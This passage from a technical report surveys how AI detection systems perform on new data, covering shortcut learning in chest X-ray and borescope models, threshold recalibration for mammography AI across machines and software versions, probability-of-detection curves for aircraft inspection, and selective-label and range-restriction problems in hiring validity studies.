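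The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sorting X-rays from two hospitals by hospital, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' data reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

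A controlled experiment supports this explanation. When Zech and colleagues selected the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test cases from those hospitals. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on test cases from the two hospitals but not in Indiana.

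Even a large test can miss a model's weakness in a subgroup if nobody has labelled the cases that belong to it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example, a model for detecting pneumothorax, in which air around a lung can make it collapse. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain through the chest wall, and about 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had drains. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a drain and 0.77 for those who did not. It was therefore worse at detecting pneumothorax in untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

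A radiologist discovered the model's reliance on drains by reading through its mistakes. Breaking down the results by age or sex might have hinted at a problem but would not have identified the cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later traced much of a performance gap between men and women to the drains, and found no significant gap once the researchers had balanced the data for them. An aircraft inspection system could fail in the same way if mechanics circled cracks in pen before photographing the training examples.

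### When a new threshold is enough

Some shifts change the scores but not the order of the cases. Suppose a system gives four healthy women scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, gives two women with cancer 60 and 80, and flags every score above 50. If a new scanner adds 15 to every score, one healthy woman rises to 55 and gets a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 65 fixes this. Now suppose the scanner blurs faint tumours, so that the woman who scored 60 scores 25. No threshold can fix this, because she now ranks below two healthy women, and any threshold low enough to catch her cancer flags them too.

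*TRUST* (2026) describes a mammography model that researchers applied to a second dataset without retraining it. They chose a new threshold on one part of that dataset and tested it on another, where the model met a target of 98% sensitivity while classifying about 13% of examinations as not needing attention. The 13% is the more informative number, because any system can meet a sensitivity target if the threshold is low enough. Google tried the same kind of repair when it had to reset the threshold at British sites.

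Choosing a new threshold did little to help networks detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs from new sources. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained 45 networks using three public collections of retinal photographs. The networks' average AUC was 0.913 on photographs from the collection they were trained on and 0.702 on photographs from the others. Using 10% of the new photographs to choose a new threshold raised specificity from 51% to 67% but lowered sensitivity from 73% to 61%, so the average of the two rose by only about two percentage points.

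A model's overall AUC can stay high at a new hospital even when the model no longer ranks some types of case correctly. Hernandez and colleagues tested models that sort slides of breast tissue into benign, atypical (abnormal but not cancer) and malignant. At a second hospital the overall AUC was 0.82 to 0.86, not far below the original 0.86 to 0.88. But at a threshold meant to catch at least 94% of atypical and malignant slides, specificity fell from about 50% to between 0% and 7%. The models could still recognize most cancers, but they had largely lost the ability to rank atypical slides above benign ones (AUC 0.45 to 0.60). A new threshold based on 100 local slides did not restore the earlier performance. The second hospital supplied only 15 atypical slides, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but specificity also fell by more than half on a separate public collection.

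### Whether broader training solves the problem

Many of the failures above involve small datasets or older models. An optimist can argue that a system trained on images from hundreds of hospitals will rarely have to process images from a scanner unlike any in its training data. An optimist can say the same of foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets before adapting them to particular tasks.

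There is good evidence that this helps. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, a model with much larger-scale pretraining classified 46% of severely low-contrast images correctly, compared with 9% for a standard model. Hernandez and colleagues tested models built on pathology foundation models, and these still separated malignant slides from the rest at the second hospital without adaptation. Adjusting the colours of the slides did not reliably help, perhaps because the pretraining had already covered most differences in staining. Rahman and colleagues found that stronger random colour changes during training cut the loss of AUC by about a quarter, from 0.211 to 0.158.

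The evidence against a full solution is at least as strong. The same foundation models produced the collapse in specificity. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that foundation models still represent the same tissue differently depending on the scanner, and its correction removed only 16% to 39% of the distance between those representations. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models which combine images and text can fail badly on particular findings even when their average accuracy is high. Rahman and colleagues gained nothing by training on two collections instead of one, though two small collections are a weak test of the optimist's claim. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review, concludes that foundation models may ease some technical problems but do not replace independent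 validation at the hospital that intends to use the system.

Broader training helps most when the inputs change, because developers can collect more kinds of images in advance. It can't establish how common cancer is at a particular hospital, which staff there have to measure. No number of old photographs can show how quickly cracks will grow in an alloy that engine makers have just started to use.

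## Tests on stored mammograms from other sites and machines

Screening programmes keep their old mammograms, and biopsies and cancer registries later show which women had cancer. Researchers can use these archives to test an AI system without affecting any patient. They run the finished software on several years of scans, apply a threshold to the scores and count the errors by comparing the results with the biopsy and registry records. If the scans come from a hospital whose images the developers never used, the test is called external validation. It is the most direct way to look for distribution shift before anyone relies on the software.

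Archives are large enough to include many cancers, even though fewer than one woman in a hundred has the disease. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* used 306,839 British cases, enough to compare results by age, breast density and ethnicity. In a simulation, one human reader paired with AI passed the test of being no worse than two human readers in every subgroup.

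A hospital may not need its whole archive to test an AI system. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025), Schurz, Solander and colleagues took one year of Swedish screening and kept all 867 examinations of women with cancer, but only 4,334 of the 40,022 others. After they weighted the healthy women to restore their true share, the error rates were nearly the same as in the full set.

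Algorithms have often done worse in external tests than their developers hoped. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for reading medical images of all kinds, published between 2015 and early 2021. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on outside data than on the developers' own. By chance alone, about half would have done worse. On measures such as AUC, the drop was at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and at least 0.10 for 21.

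The size of the loss is less certain, because Yu and colleagues had to combine different diseases and performance measures, and the outside datasets were usually smaller. They found no study characteristic that predicted a large loss. Algorithms developed on more data, or on data from more institutions, did not hold up significantly better, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. A few algorithms improved on outside data, but such improvements can be misleading, since the largest came from a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

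### A threshold that flagged half the women

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) singles out a test published in 2023 for showing what can go wrong when a hospital uses the software maker's threshold. The test, in Grampian in north-east Scotland, used 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019. Kheiron Medical Technologies ran its software, Mia version 2.0.1, on the scans without seeing the outcomes, and university researchers counted the errors.

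Kheiron and several hospitals had already tested Mia on 275,900 mammograms from more than one make of machine, as Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) report in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. Kheiron had also calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model that Grampian used.

The researchers set some of the examinations aside for choosing a new threshold. These are the results for the remaining 45,444, which included 303 cancers found at screening:

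| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, maker's threshold | 48.3% | 298 (98.3%) |
| Mia, local thresholds | 13.0% | 277 (91.4%) |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 (86.1%) |

With the maker's threshold, Mia would have called back almost half of the women. Yet its AUC on the full set was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, and a new threshold could prevent many of the excess recalls. Local calibration removed about 16,000 flags, but Mia then caught 21 fewer cancers. Even then, it flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader. It also caught 16 more cancers than the first reader, but a difference that size could be due to chance (p = 0.067).

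While looking for a local threshold, the researchers noticed that Mia's call-back rate jumped on four of the five X-ray machines, each at a different time. The image files showed that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that machine. At the first local threshold they tried, Mia flagged between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrades and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Mia had not changed. The first human reader's call-back rate barely moved, so a sudden change in the women being screened is unlikely to explain the jumps. The researchers eventually replaced the maker's threshold of 0.11 with two thresholds, 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for those from after it.

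Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, write that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. They report that the manufacturer's description of the version they hold responsible mentions a higher X-ray dose for thinner breasts and optional changes to how the machine displays implants and the edge of the breast. A hospital manager who read this description would have had little reason to expect three times as many flags.

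This was one product at one centre, so the result could be a fluke. However, in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's researchers reported a similar result with their own software. The call-back rate was 10.9% on the Hologic model used in Grampian and 6.3% on the older one.

### The same software on three makes of machine

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, directly compared three makes of mammography machine. They ran a commercial AI system, ProFound AI 3.1, on 22,673 mammograms from six sites of a Swiss screening programme in the canton of St. Gallen. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. Its developer had licensed it for all three makes.

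Blum and colleagues first chose one threshold for all the machines, then a separate one for each machine. Both times they chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The cancers include those found at screening and those diagnosed within a year of a normal result. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Machine | Cancers | Threshold | Women flagged | Sensitivity |
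|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23, shared | 23.5% | 90.5% (81.5–96.1) |
| Siemens | 74 | 37, separate | 12.9% | 87.8% (78.2–94.3) |
| Philips | 35 | 23, shared | 5.0% | 65.7% (47.8–80.9) |
| Philips | 35 | 16, separate | 8.4% | 77.1% (59.9–89.6) |
| GE | 21 | 23, shared | 22.7% | 90.5% (69.6–98.8) |
| GE | 21 | 30, separate | 17.2% | 90.5% (69.6–98.8) |

With the shared threshold, the software missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips machines and 7 of the 74 on Siemens machines. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Philips images got lower scores. The median score for a cancer found at screening was 28 on Philips machines and about 75 on the other two makes. Differences in age, breast density and family history did not explain why Philips images in general scored lower.

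Separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged across all machines from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers the software caught from 109 to 111 of 130. On Philips machines, it caught 27 of 35 cancers instead of 23. Radiologists had caught 33 of those 35 without AI, and Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines.

That conclusion is reasonable as a precaution, but it rests on only 35 cancers. Each one moves the sensitivity by almost three percentage points, and with separate thresholds the Philips and Siemens intervals overlap widely. A lower threshold would probably have raised the sensitivity above 77.1%, because the software flagged a smaller share of women on Philips machines than on the others. The data do show clearly that the shared threshold was wrong for Philips machines.

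Schurz and colleagues tested three other AI systems in Sweden, and all three did significantly better on Philips images than on GE images, so AI does not always read Philips images badly. When the researchers set the threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, false alarms rose by 63% to 442%. When they set it on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that their software was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at the company says most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has published no details.

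### How typical these results are

Ciurescu and colleagues found 26 studies of AI in breast screening from the decade to the end of 2025. Fourteen of them, with 1.2 million examinations, reported an AUC that the reviewers could combine, and the average was 0.890. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 0.731 to 0.960. At the lower end, the software would be clearly worse than an average radiologist.

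Results did not measurably improve between 2019 and 2025. Studies that added cancer cases to their samples did no better than studies of ordinary screening populations. The four European studies had similar results, at about 0.93, while six from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.84. Ciurescu and colleagues warn against attributing this gap to geography, since the studies also used different products, versions and ways of reading. Because of those differences, the wide interval does not measure how much any one product varies between hospitals, but its width does mean that a buyer can't take the average as a forecast.

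The reviewers could count detected cancers and false alarms in nine studies. On average, the software caught 73% of cancers and correctly cleared 92% of healthy women, but the researchers had chosen their thresholds in different ways. In three studies they set the threshold to match the specificity of human readers, in four they used one from the vendor or built into the model, and in two they picked the one that worked best on the test cases.

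Of the 26 studies, 21 named both the system and its version. Readers cannot tell exactly which software produced the results in the other five. Only seven studies reported results by breast density, even though dense tissue can hide tumours.

### What stored scans cannot show

The archive records what doctors found, and they mostly looked where radiologists had told them to. Suppose two radiologists missed a small tumour, so the woman was not called back for a biopsy, and the AI flags it. The test counts the flag as correct if she was diagnosed before the follow-up ended, and as a false alarm otherwise. A cancer that the radiologists caught is always in the records. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* lists this among its limitations because it may favour the human readers in the comparison.

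Longer follow-up reduces the problem, and the effect can be large. Schurz and colleagues scored one set of radiologists' decisions against four lengths of follow-up. The radiologists' measured sensitivity fell from 93% with one year of follow-up to 73% with two, 54% with three and 33% with four. The radiologists beat all three AI systems with one or two years of follow-up and matched them with three. Blum and colleagues had only one year, so their comparison with radiologists probably favors the radiologists. Their comparison between machines is more reliable because the follow-up was the same for each.

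But long follow-up also includes cancers that nobody could have seen at screening. In Grampian, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 86 women with interval cancers and found no visible tumour in 68. Mia flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers at the local thresholds, but some of these successes were luck, since flagging 13% of women at random would have caught about 18. A fairer count would include a cancer only if Mia marked its location.

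Choosing the threshold on the test cases makes a system look better than it is, because the threshold also fits chance features of that sample. Blum and colleagues did this because they had too few cancers to split the data. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* also took its cut-offs from its own sample, and acknowledges that these may not suit other programmes. Warren and colleagues avoided the problem by having the developer set the threshold on 10,000 cases from each centre, then removing all of those women from the test. Using separate cases takes a lot of data. For the calibration in Grampian, Kheiron received scans from 200 women with cancer, about as many as the programme finds in 25,000 examinations.

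Studies sometimes exclude scans that a hospital would still have to read. Blum and colleagues left out 4,256 examinations from a site whose machine was incompatible with the software for most of the study, and another 485 that the software could not process.

Finally, the radiologists in the archive made their decisions without seeing the AI's output, so their decisions can't show how radiologists would respond to it. Blum and colleagues treated every flag as a call-back, which no programme would allow. In practice a panel of radiologists would discuss the flagged cases, and even with separate thresholds there would be about twice as many as the panel discusses now. Tired radiologists might start to dismiss correct flags. Radiologists might also ignore a suspicious spot on a Philips image because the score was low, not knowing that Philips scores are usually low.

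### What a result applies to

Updating the AI can change its results as much as changing the machine. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the AI system Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, at 45.0% and 44.5%, but the two versions gave the highest score to partly different cancers. Of 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the highest score with the newer version and 24 lost it. The newer version was better overall, but it would still have missed some cancers that the older one flagged.

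X-ray machines vary at least as much. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines in the United Kingdom in 2023 and early 2024. The machines included seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software, for a total of 36 combinations before counting differences in image processing and X-ray dose. Mackenzie and colleagues did not run any AI on the images, so they could not tell how these differences would affect its results. Most of the differences may be harmless, although the upgrade in Grampian also looked harmless.

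A test result applies only to one version of the AI, one type of machine with its software, and one threshold for flagging scans. When the AI changes, a hospital can run the new version on its stored scans and compare it with the old one within days. It can't do this when the machine changes, because it has no stored scans from the new set-up. It can notice a jump in flags within weeks, but it has to wait for diagnoses, in some cases for years, to find out how many cancers the AI now misses.

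## Inspection experiments on aircraft parts

Stored mammograms are useful for testing because biopsy and follow-up records show which patients had cancer. Aircraft shops rarely have similar records to confirm which parts in their inspection photographs were flawed. Aviation relies instead on experiments in which engineers collect or make parts with flaws of known size, mix them with sound parts and ask inspectors to find the flaws.

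### From cracked specimens to a90/95

Engineers summarize the results in a probability of detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size, a. When each result is simply a hit or a miss, engineers often fit a logistic curve:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁ ln a)])

β₁ sets how steeply detection improves with size, and β₀ shifts the whole curve towards smaller or larger flaws. Suppose a is in millimetres, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 4. The inspection then finds 6% of cracks 0.5 mm long, 50% of those 1 mm long and 94% of those 2 mm long. The detection rate reaches 90% at about 1.7 mm, a size engineers call a90.

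The estimate of a90 comes from a limited number of cracks, so the true value is about as likely to be above the estimate as below it. Engineers therefore use the upper end of its confidence range, a90/95, which would exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) describes this 90/95 target as best practice. A maintenance planner can assume that the last inspection missed a crack of about this size, and schedule the next inspection before the crack could grow to a dangerous length.

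The standard guide to these experiments is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), known as MIL-HDBK-1823A. It sets a minimum of 60 flawed sites when each result is recorded as a hit or a miss, and recommends 120 for more precision. At least three times as many sites should be sound, to measure false alarms. The specimens should match real parts in shape, material and surface, and flaws of the same size should produce similar signals. Testers should pick inspectors at random instead of using the best one, and neither the inspectors nor the inspection system should become familiar with the specimens. For a system built with machine learning, this means the training data may not include any photograph of a test part.

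The sites must also be independent, so that what an inspector knows about one does not affect the result at another. Even then, pooling the results can mislead. In one of the handbook's examples, analysts combined data from four engine disks into an average curve that did not describe any of them.

A lower threshold improves the curve but causes more false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) therefore warns that the a90/95 values of two methods are comparable only if the methods have the same false-alarm rate.

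### What airline inspectors find

The *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Sandia National Laboratories, provides a detailed baseline for human inspectors. Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days looking for damage, mostly with a flashlight. In one task, they searched manufactured panels with 117 cracks that started under rivet heads, and each found between 22 and 77. The crack length at which an inspector reached 90% detection was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches (4 to 9 mm) for eleven of them and 0.91 inches (23 mm) for the twelfth. On the same kind of panel, a typical inspector with an eddy-current probe, which senses cracks electrically, reached 90% detection at about 0.1 inches.

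The detection curve has to be reported with the false-alarm rate because it doesn't show how often an inspector reports cracks at sound sites. Two of the inspectors found 73 and 69 cracks and reached 90% detection at almost the same crack length, but one made 40 false calls at the 382 sound sites and the other made 2.

Videos of the work suggested that most inspectors missed more cracks by never noticing them than by noticing and dismissing them. Software that examines all of an image could help, provided the camera has covered the whole part.

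The inspectors also examined a real Boeing 737 that had developed cracks in service. In one area, 24 of 98 metal clips were cracked. The inspectors each found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips and made 1 to 12 false calls. Those who did well on the panels did not do noticeably better than the others on the clips.

The POD curve for 49 other cracks around the aircraft was close to useless. The estimated length for 50% detection was 4.5 inches, with a 95% interval from 2 to 72 inches, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 inches on the panels. The cracks were in many different structures, and whether an inspector found one depended little on its length. For example, all twelve inspectors reported a frame broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above the break. Some of the others may have assumed that the repair to the break would cover this crack. The detection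 rates are probably too high, because the FAA's list of 49 includes only cracks that at least one inspector found.

Many of the cracks were smaller than those that airlines rely on inspectors to find, so missing them did not necessarily make the aircraft unsafe. But the contrast with the panels suggests that an AI system, too, may do much worse on a whole aircraft than its a90/95 from neat, similar specimens would indicate.

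The independence rule was hard to keep on the 737. Several inspectors who found a crack on one side of the aircraft said the matching part on the other side would be cracked too.

### People and software on the same blades

In *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, Aust and Pons (2022) tested how well people and machines inspected compressor blades from the V2500, a common airliner engine. The 50 participants worked for an engine maintenance company, but only 18 inspected parts every day. The set included undamaged blades and blades with nicks, dents, bends or tears, with an emphasis on borderline cases. Deposits on some blades suggest they had been in service.

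| Test | Items | People's accuracy | Machine's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of removed blades | 118 images | 76.2% | 48.8% (conventional image processing) |
| Borescope images | 20 images | 63.8% | 47.4% (AI) |
| Blades in the hand | 26 blades | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) |

Only the borescope test used machine learning. The AI, a commercial prototype, took 25 milliseconds per image, compared with about 21 seconds for a person. It gave false alarms about half as often as people did, but missed every bend and many nicks and dents. In several images, it also marked harmless deposits as damage while missing damage that looked similar. The conventional software detected 42.2% of the damage in the photographs and flagged 27.8% of the undamaged blades.

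Twenty images are too few to rank people and AI with confidence. The AI's score of 47% on 20 images is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 68%, a range that includes the human score. Aust and Pons report the difference as statistically significant, but all 50 people looked at the same 20 images, so the result is weak evidence of how people or the AI would do on other images. The test also gave the AI still images, while in practice it would get several views of each blade as the engine turned. The prototype dates from 2022 or earlier, so its score is a poor guide to current systems.

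The 3D scanner got a perfect score, but Aust and Pons did not test it on blades with built-up deposits, which matters because it detects any departure from the blade's intended shape. It also can't scan blades inside an assembled engine. When participants saw the same blade twice, they made the same decision 82.5% of the time, while all three machines always repeated theirs. The machines' consistency is useful in a workshop, but it also means that rerunning the software on the same images provides no new evidence about its error rate.

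### Many frames from a few engines

In a more recent experiment with far more images, *Robust AI-Assisted HPC Borescope Inspection*, Tse (2026) trained a network to detect dents and nicks in the high-pressure compressor, using 58,269 frames of real borescope footage from seven engines. Tse then used the network's scores to classify each stage, or ring of blades, as damaged, clean or in need of human review. The test used engines that were not in the training data.

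On 48 stages from six engines, the software had a sensitivity of 86.7% (95% interval 70.3% to 94.7%) and a specificity of 77.8% (54.8% to 91.0%). It cleared 37.5% of the stages as clean, which Tse counts as a reduction in workload. These percentages are consistent with the software flagging 26 of 30 damaged stages and clearing 14 of 18 clean ones. If so, 4 of the 18 stages it cleared were damaged and, unless a person checked them, would have gone back into service with a dent or nick that the inspection was meant to find. On a further engine Tse had kept aside, the sensitivity was only 68.6%. Tse did not compare the software with inspectors.

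The number of frames says little about how much evidence there is. If m frames come from each engine, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two frames from the same engine, then n frames are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent frames. With 58,269 frames from seven engines and an assumed correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about 70. Filming the same engines for longer would barely raise it. The 48 stages share this problem, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published intervals, which treat the stages as independent.

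Photographs of single blades raise the same issue. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) describes a system that photographs each engine blade from 12 positions. A test on 120 such images would cover only ten blades. If a developer splits the images at random between training and testing, most blades will appear in both sets, and the software may score well partly because it recognizes blades from its training images.

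Tse also found a shortcut of the kind that misled the pneumonia networks. Borescope footage has an overlay of labels, icons and times. A network given only this overlay, with no view of the blades, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of up to 93%. After Tse blacked out the overlay, the balanced accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

The network performed worse when the camera's view changed. When Tse trained it on views of the blades' leading edges and tips and tested it on views of their roots, its average balanced accuracy was 50.1%.

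A change in lighting can impair defect detection even more than a change in viewpoint. In *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven detection networks on engine blades, using a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms. The networks scored between 86.8 and 92.1 on images like those used in training. Scores fell by 4 to 7 points with a new background, 9 to 18 with a new viewpoint, and 14 to 22 with new lighting. These tests covered inspection during manufacturing, and the drops could be larger for blades in service, which also have dirt and wear.

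Wang and colleagues reduced the losses with a network that keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives. They report a 13.7% improvement under changed lighting. But these adjustments make assurance harder, because the network in use differs slightly from the one that was tested. An inspector would need to recheck it regularly on parts with known flaws.

### Artificial flaws

Serious cracks are rare in service, and the airlines that find them do not always keep the parts. Testers therefore cut notches into undamaged metal, grow cracks in a laboratory or add flaws to images. According to the Department of Defense, artificial cracks that do not resemble real ones can make a test "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". It considers notches cut with electric sparks good enough for checking that a scan covers the right area, but not for measuring how a system responds to real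 fatigue cracks.

Koskinen (2021) trained a neural network to find flaws in ultrasonic scans, using notches, cracks from solidifying metal or simple simulated flaws as training examples. How well the network detected other flaws depended on which type it was trained on. It performed well on flaws larger than those in the training data, but the smallest flaw in that data affected its a90/95. A buyer who sees only the final a90/95 would not know that it depends partly on which training examples the developer chose.

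A more realistic method is to take the image of a real flaw, alter it and insert it somewhere else. *Automated defect detection in digital radiography of aerospace welds using deep learning* (Tyystjärvi, Virkkunen and colleagues, 2022) reports that training on such "virtual flaws" significantly improved the performance of a network that reads X-rays of welds, especially when there were few images or a type of flaw was rare. The method was needed because little public data was available at the time. The largest public collection of industrial X-rays had 88 images of welds, while one medical collection had 224,316 chest X-rays.

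Artificial flaws are less risky in training than in testing. If the network learns the wrong thing from them, a test on real flaws can reveal it. But if the test flaws are artificial too, especially if they are copies of the same few originals, the network may score well because it has learned to recognize the way the developers make flaws.

This problem is older than AI. NASA traced the history of the standard flaw sizes it uses for spaceflight hardware. Most inspectors were supposed to find flaws of these sizes 90% of the time, but most of the sizes did not meet that standard. The reasons included how testers made the flaws in the 1970s, the range of sizes they chose and their crude statistics.

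### POD curves for learned detectors

A tester can build a POD curve for a learned detector the same way as for a person. The software gives each specimen a score, a threshold turns the score into a hit or a miss, and the tester fits the curve to the results. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) did this for a network that analyzes ultrasonic scans. It used hits and misses because finding a flaw in a noisy weld depends on recognizing a pattern, not just on signal strength. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) applies the methods of MIL-HDBK-1823A to software that detects cracks in photographs. The procedure would be the same for engines, although inspecting them for cracks is very different from inspecting bridges.

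The borescope and blade experiments above did not produce POD curves. Their scores combine results for damage of different sizes, so a planner can't use them to calculate an a90/95 or decide how often to inspect an engine.

The usual logistic curve also assumes that the detection rate approaches 100% as flaws get larger, which may not be true of AI. Suppose a network misses 15% of bends, however large, because its training data included too few of them. Its true detection rate for bends never reaches 90%, so it has no a90 for them, but the fitted curve will still produce one. A tester can guard against this by including large flaws of every type and reporting each miss, even though large flaws add little to the precision of the curve.

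Tyystjärvi, Fridolf and colleagues (2024), in *Deploying Machine Learning for Radiography of Aerospace Welds*, found a way to learn about detection from production data, without knowing where all the flaws are. They assumed that the number of flaws falls exponentially with size. If N is the total number of flaws and λ describes how quickly they become rarer, the software should report flaws of size a at a rate proportional to

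N × POD(a) × e^(−λa)

If the software reports fewer small flaws than the exponential distribution predicts, the shortfall indicates how many it misses. This could provide a running check on a system in use, but only if the exponential assumption holds for the small flaws that nobody sees. The method also can't detect a miss rate that is the same for flaws of every size. Software that misses a fifth of all flaws in this way produces the same pattern as perfect software inspecting parts with a fifth fewer flaws.

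There is even less evidence for the outside of the aircraft. *A Quantitative Assessment of Advanced NDI Techniques for Detecting Flaws* (Roach and Rice, 2014) describes an experiment on carbon-composite panels with deliberately made flaws, which compared airline inspectors using ordinary ultrasound with newer methods such as laser ultrasound and heat imaging. The newer methods were mainly ways of sensing damage, not AI systems for interpreting the results. Researchers have since trained neural networks on ultrasonic scans of carbon fibre, as in *3-DUSSS* (2024), which aims to outline flaws without hand-labelled examples. But there appears to be no published experiment in which such a network and airline inspectors examined the same aircraft panels without being given the flaws' locations.

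Several research groups have developed software to find damage in drone images of wings and fuselages, but there seem to be no published comparisons with inspectors that report false alarms and the number of flaws missed at each size. Without them, an airline can't tell whether a drone would find the dents and cracks that its inspectors now find, or how many extra inspections the false alarms would cause.

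## Validity studies and experiments on hiring screens

An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it cannot check that decision the way an engineer can check a suspect turbine blade by cutting it open. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a known outcome.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs and 40 of them would do well. The employer hires 20 people, of whom 12 do well and eight do not. It can calculate from its records that 60% of its hires were good, but it can't tell that it hired only 30% of the good applicants, because it doesn't know that 28 of the people it turned away would have done well.

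Old hiring records are also a poor test of new software. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, explains that if an algorithm selects a candidate whom the firm did not interview, researchers can't see how the interview would have gone. They can score the algorithm only on candidates whom recruiters also chose.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) proposes a partial remedy for organizations where several people make the decisions. A lenient recruiter hires some applicants a strict one would reject, and those hires' performance is evidence about the strict recruiter's mistakes. The method works best if applicants are assigned to recruiters more or less at random, and it provides little evidence about people every recruiter would reject.

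*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that anyone can compare two groups' selection rates directly, without knowing how applicants would perform on the job, which is why impact ratios are easy to report. Finding out whether good applicants from both groups have the same chance of being selected is much harder, because many good applicants are rejected and their job performance is never observed.

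### Correlations between scores and performance

Psychologists usually measure criterion validity, the correlation between people's scores and a later measure of their work, often a supervisor's rating. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, so scores with a validity of 0.4 account for 16%.

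A study of people who got the job usually underestimates this correlation. If a firm hires only applicants who score above 70, it never sees how those with 40 would have done, and the remaining differences in score are small compared with everything else that affects performance. This is called range restriction. The standard correction, as in R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, is

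R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²)

where r is the correlation among the people hired, s is the standard deviation of their scores, S is the standard deviation among all applicants, and R is the estimated correlation for all applicants. Suppose a firm hires the half of its applicants with the highest scores. The standard deviation falls to 0.60 of its original value, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, so S/s is 1.67. A correlation of 0.25 among the hires then becomes 0.40.

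This correction is right only if the firm used the score in question to select people. Sackett and colleagues argue that psychologists had applied it far too widely. In about 80% of validity studies, researchers tested current employees, whom employers had chosen by some other method. Their scores usually vary at least 90% as much as applicants' scores, so the correction should raise 0.25 to no more than about 0.28.

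Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare their revised estimates with the ones that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998:

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
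| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

These are averages, and validity varies considerably between workplaces. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues' figures imply a validity below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. A method with good average validity may therefore still have low validity in a particular employer's workplace.

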